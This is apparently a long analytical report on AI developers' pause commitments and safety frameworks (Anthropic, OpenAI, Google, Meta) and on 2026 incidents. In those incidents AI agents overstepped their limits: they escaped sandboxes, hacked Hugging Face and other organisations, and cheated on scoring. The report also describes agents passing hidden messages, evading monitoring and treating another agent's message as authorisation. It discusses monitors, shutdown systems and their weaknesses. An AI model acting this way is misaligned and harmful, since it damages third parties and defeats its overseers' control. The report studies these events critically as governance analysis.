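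That clause limits the promised delay to roughly the length of Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals kept working, it would be free to resume after about three months even if the danger were unchanged. The clause may also seldom apply. When Amodei announced a delay in November 2026, he said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that close will presumably have a comparable model "soon".

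Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety case. It would then match their level of protection before continuing. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

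The policy's new reporting duties are more definite. Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress. It describes these as ambitious goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. By April 2026 it had met two of them, by launching a set of unconventional security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were fairly easy to verify, and neither required the company to delay or withhold anything.

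Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest models it uses internally. The report sets out the evidence on each threat, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. At least 200 employees must see the full text. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

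### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's main defence is that one company's pause does little good. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In June 2026 it argued instead that the world as a whole should be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

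METR had raised the same problem in 2023 and proposed an escape clause that let a developer continue if it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic has adopted something similar. If it decides to proceed largely because rivals pose the same danger anyway, it must publish its comparison with those rivals, and the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These requirements are a real burden, and they are the strongest answer to those who say that version 3 contains nothing binding. But METR's clause was an exception to a general promise to stop, while Anthropic now promises to stop only in the exceptional cases listed in its appendix.

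Amodei's own account of how Anthropic influences its rivals is also in tension with the argument. In his November essay he wrote that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice once a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. If ordinary safety practices spread this way, a pause might spread too. It may not, because a company gives up much more by halting a training run than by copying a testing method.

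The other defence is that recommendations are more honest than a promise a company cannot keep, which leads lawmakers and customers to rely on protection that does not exist. Some of the safeguards Anthropic recommends for the most capable models, such as security against the best-resourced states, may be beyond any one company for years. Critics can answer that Anthropic could have kept its 2023 pledge without achieving the safeguards, because it promised to stop if it lacked them, and a company can always stop. The defence therefore has to be that Anthropic would not have stopped for long. That may well be true, but anyone who argues it concedes much of what critics said about voluntary promises.

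The critics' main charge is that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it began to constrain the company. The timing supports them, because Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's best reply is that it had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, so the old policy was not blocking the model. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones continued, had not yet arisen. If a company thinks its rule is bad, it is better to change the rule before it applies than to break it afterwards.

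We can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic was repairing a badly designed rule or escaping an inconvenient one, because a company would have reason to do either when it saw a threshold approaching. For anyone relying on such a promise, it matters more that Anthropic could withdraw it without the consent of anyone it was meant to protect. In the inequality given earlier, q is the chance that someone establishes a breach. Once the company has lawfully removed the promise, q falls to zero and no penalty for breach can have any effect.

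### How much change developers disclose

Anthropic announced the end of its unilateral pledge and explained it at length. Smaller changes to developers' frameworks are easier to miss. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) sought to measure how many of these changes the developers disclosed. He collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy they had issued to explain a revision.

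Zhu took each commitment in an older version and looked for its counterpart in the next. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, binding force, disclosure or consequence. He coded a change as announced if a person who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. He coded it as partially announced if the account only referred to a group of commitments, for instance by mentioning less prescriptive safeguards, and as silent otherwise.

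| Revision | Material changes | Silent | Silent or partially announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 15% | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 41% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 11% | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 42% | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 62% | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 25% | 71% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 24% | 57% |

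Developers did not announce 118 (30 per cent) of the 392 material changes in these eight revisions and only partially announced another 134 (34 per cent), which together make up the study's headline figure of 64 per cent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the study gives no rate for it. Across all twelve revisions, excluding newly added commitments, three quarters of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Developers did not fully announce 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

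In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It did not say that it had removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for its smaller revisions, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

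The study has substantial limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, helped with the first round of coding and then carried out the reliability checks. When two further Claude models judged whether each change was announced, their agreement with the final codes was below the level researchers normally require even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partially announced, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64. The 64 per cent also fell to 49 when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. He had no comparable figures from other industries, and he does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything. People who write a changelog tend to describe the themes they had in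 mind, and may overlook individual commitments that changed.

### The delay of November 2026

In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was already moving staff to safety projects and added more than 100 people, including some senior technical leaders. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

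No trigger had fired before the November delay, which Amodei said was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred (Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*). By contrast, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) linked an earlier pause in some of Anthropic's training to two incidents that came to light in July. Anthropic's policy did not require the November delay, and the company would have broken no promise by starting on time. The condition for resuming is that the company itself is satisfied.

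This is evidence of Anthropic's good intentions. A company that acts before an accident, when it doesn't have to, probably cares about safety for its own sake, which is the S in the inequality. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop if it had more to lose. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. The announcement did not seem to hurt Anthropic's share price. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November after raising a record $81 billion, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Other news may have moved the price, and any ground Anthropic loses to its rivals will show only later.

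Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model to help build that model's successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of the next. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and he proposes limits on recursive self-improvement as part of future legislation. For example, if a company produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave the newest model 106 days to work on its successor, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave it 30 to 60. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next generation at once, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

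Global News took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure. A more charitable explanation is that a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic would lose less ground during a long wait. Both explanations imply that Anthropic has made its voluntary wait much shorter than its chief executive thinks advisable.

Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. This resembles the acceleration that would make a model "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, but the two measures differ. Anthropic's test requires aggregate AI progress to be twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Anthropic decides whether that has happened,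 and it had rewritten the definition twice since February. Even if it found that the threshold had been met, the policy would require it to delay only in the competitive situations described in the appendix.

Amodei made one broader promise in the essay. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The trigger for this if-then commitment is a change in the company's own beliefs. Zvi objected that Amodei had not explained how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong, or why it would then stop.

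### What Anthropic told investors

A month before the delay, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering. The company defined its purpose as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, but warned investors that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In an earlier draft, Anthropic warned that models' awareness of tests significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In the same draft, it described safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns, and as competing for funds with computing power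 and staff. Separately, it said that safety had taken about 6 per cent of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company but would not slow down on its own. He also found that its core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Gloomy warnings are normal in prospectuses, which are written to protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic did then delay pretraining on its own, which is more than investors would have expected from Zvi's reading. But the 14-day wait restrains the activity that Anthropic had told investors its success depends on, so it has a strong reason to keep the wait short.

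Shareholders have little say in such decisions. According to Zvi, the founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, however many shares Anthropic issues. Public shareholders can also vote on these matters, but they cannot outvote the founders until the special share lapses.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing Anthropic has to an independent check. It has five financially disinterested members, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor's guide that predates the public filing. The Trust's class of shares has no economic value but lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. In principle it could elect directors who favoured a pause, who could then press the chief executive to order one. This would be slow, and Zvi found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He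 expects it to run the company only once enough of the founders have left, and regards it as a good governance body but not a safety body.

Under the current policy, the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparison with its rivals, it needs the Trust's approval of the report, which is the closest the Trust comes to a veto. Anthropic does not specify in the policy what happens if the Trust refuses. If Anthropic instead relies on the safety of its own models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves and inform the Trust afterwards. The Trust cannot order a pause under the policy.

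## The intrusions of 2026 and how four developers responded

Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026. OpenAI's promise to halt development was still in force that July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. The companies had mostly written their promises with dangers other than these intrusions in mind.

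### OpenAI's promises before July 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two levels for each area: High, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical, at which it creates a danger with no ready precedent.

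In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

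A model at High needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of suitable safeguards for High but none for Critical. If a model came near Critical, OpenAI would therefore have to write the standard that allowed it to continue development. It said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

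OpenAI treated misalignment as one way a dangerous ability could cause harm, and did not make it a separate trigger. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it in-house on a large scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that no other category triggers these safeguards.

To show that these safeguards are good enough, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims: that the model can't act autonomously, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and monitoring systems would catch harmful acts in time, and that the system around the model leaves it no way to do harm. A year before the intrusion, OpenAI listed "trying to escape a container" (an isolated computing environment) as evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions. But an escape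 attempt undermines only that claim, and OpenAI could still rely on another.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an incident trigger was a promise to respond if it found reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected. It would check the evidence and review whether the safeguards were sufficient, but it did not promise to stop anything during the review.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses each model and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and can accept any remaining risk or act without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues the claim in its title. That claim seems too strong, since the framework contains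 an explicit halt, but it is hard to refute because the chief executive can accept remaining risk.

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its own requirements in the relevant area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

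The clause is narrower than Karnofsky's sample wording, which would let a company drop its commitments altogether, and it requires a public admission, as METR's version did. Its weak point is the comparison with the rival, because almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective if the rival had no safeguards. The limit on overall risk would then be the main constraint, and OpenAI could argue that its model adds little danger once a similar one is already available. OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its August and September accounts of the halts described below.

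### The intrusion into Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. Copies of a model worked as separate agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Some agents found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, and an internal team noticed both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the messages were, so they fixed the faults they had found and restarted tests of the models' hacking ability.

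OpenAI ran those tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products, to see what the models could do. Agents that were stuck on a test began looking for answers elsewhere. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data and credentials. Most of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity.

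Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

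OpenAI had missed several warning signs over the preceding weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's technical report. Written triggers might have helped here, even if OpenAI was not tempted to break its word. The team that saw unauthorised internet access in May had evidence of a serious problem almost eight weeks before the company understood it. If a rule had required stopping the training run after any such access, the team could have acted without first working out what the access meant.

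### The halts of July and August

OpenAI had already paused internal access to a long-running model that summer. It wrote in a post on 20 July that the model often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models would have stopped and reported back to the user.

The same day, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the intrusion and later deactivated the model, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way of running code, then let other workloads resume as it judged each one safe.

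OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Other research could continue, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to more secure systems. It described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended, so outsiders could not check it at the time.

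The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

No written trigger clearly required any of these halts. The framework had no clause on intrusions, and the damage was far below its definition of severe harm. Someone could argue that the intrusion itself showed Critical ability, because agents had found unknown flaws and entered another company's live systems without human direction. That argument depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether one success is enough. OpenAI evidently did not think the intrusion showed Critical ability, since it later called a different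 model the first it had designated Critical.

In a later post, OpenAI wrote that the summer pause had put into action its commitment to slow or stop whenever proceeding would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". The commitment has no measure of what is unacceptable, so almost any pause would honour it, and an outsider could hardly ever prove a breach.

The halts still count in OpenAI's favour. It stopped work that its framework allowed it to continue, and said this had caused great cost and delay to its research. In the earlier inequality, q (the chance that someone establishes a breach) was close to zero, so the company must have acted to protect its reputation or because it wanted the added safety. But the intrusion was public and embarrassing by then, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have stopped for as long after an incident that only its staff knew about. Its inaction in May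 and June isn't encouraging.

### Astra and the Critical level

The capability trigger became relevant on 7 August because of a model that had no part in the intrusion. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had decided this the night before, based on tests from the preceding few days and the views of experts.

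The framework required the resulting slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. The company could defend this with two arguments that fit the framework's wording. First, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, but it had not found that it had. Second, it had now specified stricter controls, so it could say that work under those controls met the condition for continuing.

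The wording allowed this because OpenAI had left the Critical standard blank. It had defined the trigger in some detail, looked for the ability, and reported an unwelcome result within a day. But it wrote the conditions for continuing itself, only when it had to act, in a hurry and with a model waiting. It had not updated the framework in advance, and on 18 August it still described the revision as future work.

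On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests of attempts to get round their restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

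OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a very large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. However, the Hugging Face intrusion was widely known by September, so Astra may have left the targets alone because it recognised them as planted.

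### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and an employee began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July OpenAI had taken more than a week to notice an intrusion into another company.

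After containing the incident, OpenAI halted all training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The framework did not require so broad a halt. OpenAI seems to have exempted less capable models. In describing what it restarted, it mentions only training and internal use, which suggests that it did not withdraw its products from customers.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI had told teams of AI agents to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. OpenAI said the exercise had not found a route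 to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort, and the models are known for their persistence.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The day before, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An outside check of the fixes could have been a condition for restarting, and two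 suitable organisations already had some access.

By October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found this activity through a broad review that began after July. An outside research lab, Transluce, reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched activity it had previously traced to the company.

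On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. It was still withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-November.

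Of the halts, this one came closest to a response to misalignment itself, because OpenAI withheld a model over how it behaved. The framework could have supported the decision. A model that exceeds its authority undermines the claim that it follows instructions, and OpenAI promised not to release a High or Critical model without adequate safeguards. But no rule specified how much unauthorised behaviour should block a release, so different managers could have seen the same results and released the model with extra monitoring. Withholding the release also did not by itself restrict the model's use inside the company.

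### What OpenAI wrote down afterwards

OpenAI made the most precise commitment of the summer, which concerns single runs. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this behaviour trigger, doubt is enough to pause the activity, whereas most of the promises examined so far let work continue until someone proves that there is a danger.

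A strict default makes sense at this level because stopping one run is cheap. Suppose a stoppage costs $10,000 and ignoring a real escape costs $1 million (both figures are invented). By the rule given earlier, responders should stop the run whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1 per cent. Halting all frontier training costs far more, and OpenAI has published no comparable deadline for doing so.

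The rule depends on the monitors. OpenAI estimates that running them adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work they monitor. When the company replayed the July activity through its new system, it got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had refined its monitors with the July behaviour in mind, so this result probably overstates how well they work. The 15-minute detection in September is better evidence because that incident was new to the monitors.

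In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI work (listed under 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page). It stops a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own way to shut the work down. Such a tool makes it easier to keep a promise to stop, but staff must still decide to use it.

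OpenAI's larger proposal was to require safety cases during training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, provides for a safety review between stages of a model's development and for stronger evidence throughout training that the model behaves as intended. OpenAI accepted that this would slow its releases. It also said it would keep the environments in which it trains frontier models off the live internet. These changes appear in a safety paper separate from the Preparedness Framework, and do not by themselves supply the framework's missing Critical standard.

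A safety case reverses the burden of proof. The developer may continue only if it can give good reasons to think the next stage is safe, whereas a capability trigger lets it continue unless a test reveals a danger. The July tests show that the quality of those reasons matters. If OpenAI had needed to argue that its monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, the argument would have failed, because it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on those tests. But OpenAI could have argued instead that the sandbox would hold, and a reviewer might well have accepted that argument and allowed the tests to start, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. A requirement for two independent lines of defence would have caught the problem.

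### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. It found the intrusions by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during cybersecurity tests by Irregular, a security start-up. Google reported on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability.

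| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Action | Earlier commitment that applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–12 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning; largest run held until 28 August | Review of safeguards, with no duty to pause |
| OpenAI: Astra's hacking ability | Early August tests | 6 August | 7 August | Pause of Astra work below the new security standard | Halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified |
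| OpenAI: internet access in training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | 11-day halt of training and internal use | 30-minute rule for the run; none for the wider halt |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Not given | 28 September | Release withheld | Adequate safeguards before release |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Review of past runs | 30 July | Pause of some training | Reports on risk, with no general duty to pause |
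| Meta: one company | Not given | Not given | 5 August | No halt in KTVU's account | Halts tied to "high" and "critical" risk ratings |
| Google: three companies | May | Not given | 18 September | No halt in KTVU's account | Risk assessment once a model reaches the tracked level |

The gap between event and disclosure ranged from ten days for OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face to about four months for Google's. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose quickly, because Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the attack to the police. Anthropic deserves more credit for searching its own records and publishing what it found. Google said nothing publicly about its intrusion until a newspaper asked, and an incident trigger is of little use to outsiders if only the developer knows about the incident.

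The Anthropic review also shows how rare such events can be. If one run was responsible for each intrusion, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a developer that examined only 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding an intrusion. Most runs were presumably isolated properly, so the models had no opportunity to attack real targets, and the rate among runs with an open connection may have been far higher.

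None of the three companies had promised to stop work after an event of this kind. Google's case most clearly shows a weakness of capability triggers. Its models entered three companies' systems in May, yet months later Google did not find that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. These facts are compatible, because a model can break into a poorly guarded company without being very good at deceiving its developer. A framework aimed at the worst forms of misalignment can therefore miss quite serious incidents that happen earlier.

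### Misconfigured tests or misaligned models

Meta attributed its incident to a "misconfiguration" that gave the model internet access. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose list Zvi reproduces. Calvin added that Anthropic later walked the statement back. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

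There is a reasonable case for the companies' explanation. Testers had asked the models to hack, had often removed the usual safeguards, and had mistakenly left a way out to the real internet. A model that believes every computer it can reach is part of the exercise may attack a real company while trying to do what its developers want. In that case, the remedy would be better engineering. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the July evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

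This explanation fits some incidents much better than others. OpenAI's agents broke through controls meant to contain them, rather than using a connection that had been left open, and their written reasoning shows that some of them understood what they were doing. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was arguably unauthorised. Another held back until a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated that message as authorisation. Several agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. Since those agents could tell that the target was real and off limits, the others can't be excused on the ground that it was impossible to tell.

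The agents' aims had also drifted from the task. They were supposed to solve hacking puzzles. During the intrusion, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got it. OpenAI traced this behaviour partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating. It described the behaviour as misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot".

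Much of the disagreement comes from treating misconfiguration and misalignment as rival explanations. A badly configured network explains how a model was able to reach a company's systems, but not why it broke in. Misalignment also does not require malice. A model that breaks into a stranger's servers only to get a high score is still acting in a way that its developers did not intend and would not approve of. When Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent, he was talking about OpenAI, not the model.

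The hundredfold reduction is good news for customers but weaker evidence about the model itself, because it shows that instructions and safeguards restrain the model well when they are present. Developers most need a model to be aligned when safeguards are missing or fail, as they did in July. The question is more open for the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and depends on whether the models had reason to know that their targets were real.

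Whether some triggers fire depends on how the company explains the incident. If each company had promised to halt training on "evidence that a model has misaligned goals", Anthropic's three intrusions, as its letter explained them, would not have met that condition. OpenAI's August account would probably have met it, although a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI admitted to misaligned actions but not to misaligned goals. If the companies had instead promised to halt when a model "enters an outside organisation's systems without permission", all four would have had to act, even if they blamed the test.

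The broader wording would sometimes stop work on a well-behaved model whose testers had been careless. That seems acceptable because, whether the cause was misconfiguration or misalignment, the developer should first stop the runs, tell the victims and find out what happened. The cause affects what the developer should do only when it wants to resume. After a simple misconfiguration, it can restart once it has isolated the test properly and someone has checked the work. After misaligned conduct, it also needs evidence that the model has changed, which is slow to gather and hard to trust if the model can recognise a test. A company that classifies its own incident therefore has a financial reason to call it a misconfiguration, so somebody else should make that judgement before training restarts.

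## OpenAI's charter, its Microsoft contract and its undertakings to attorneys general

OpenAI judged its own conduct throughout the summer of 2026, but it has also made promises that outsiders have some power over. In 2018 it publicly pledged to stop competing with a safer rival in certain circumstances. From 2019 it had an agreement with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, under which the two companies' rights would change if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2025 it gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who in return did not oppose its restructuring.

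OpenAI's definition of AGI is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| | Charter pledge | Microsoft contract (October 2025 terms) | Undertakings to the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI declares that it has AGI | None specified |
| Judge | Nobody named | A panel of experts | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
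| Action | Stop competing and start assisting | Microsoft loses some of its rights | The committee may halt a release |
| Who can end it | OpenAI | The two companies together | In California, OpenAI and the attorney general together |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody named | Either company | The attorneys general |

### The pledge to stop and assist

In its Charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI said it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

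This trigger depends on a rival's progress, not on any danger in OpenAI's own models. The idea behind it is sensible, because OpenAI would help the leading developer instead of racing it, which lowers that developer's C, the cost of acting in the inequality given earlier. But the pledge makes C enormous for OpenAI, which would be giving up the race.

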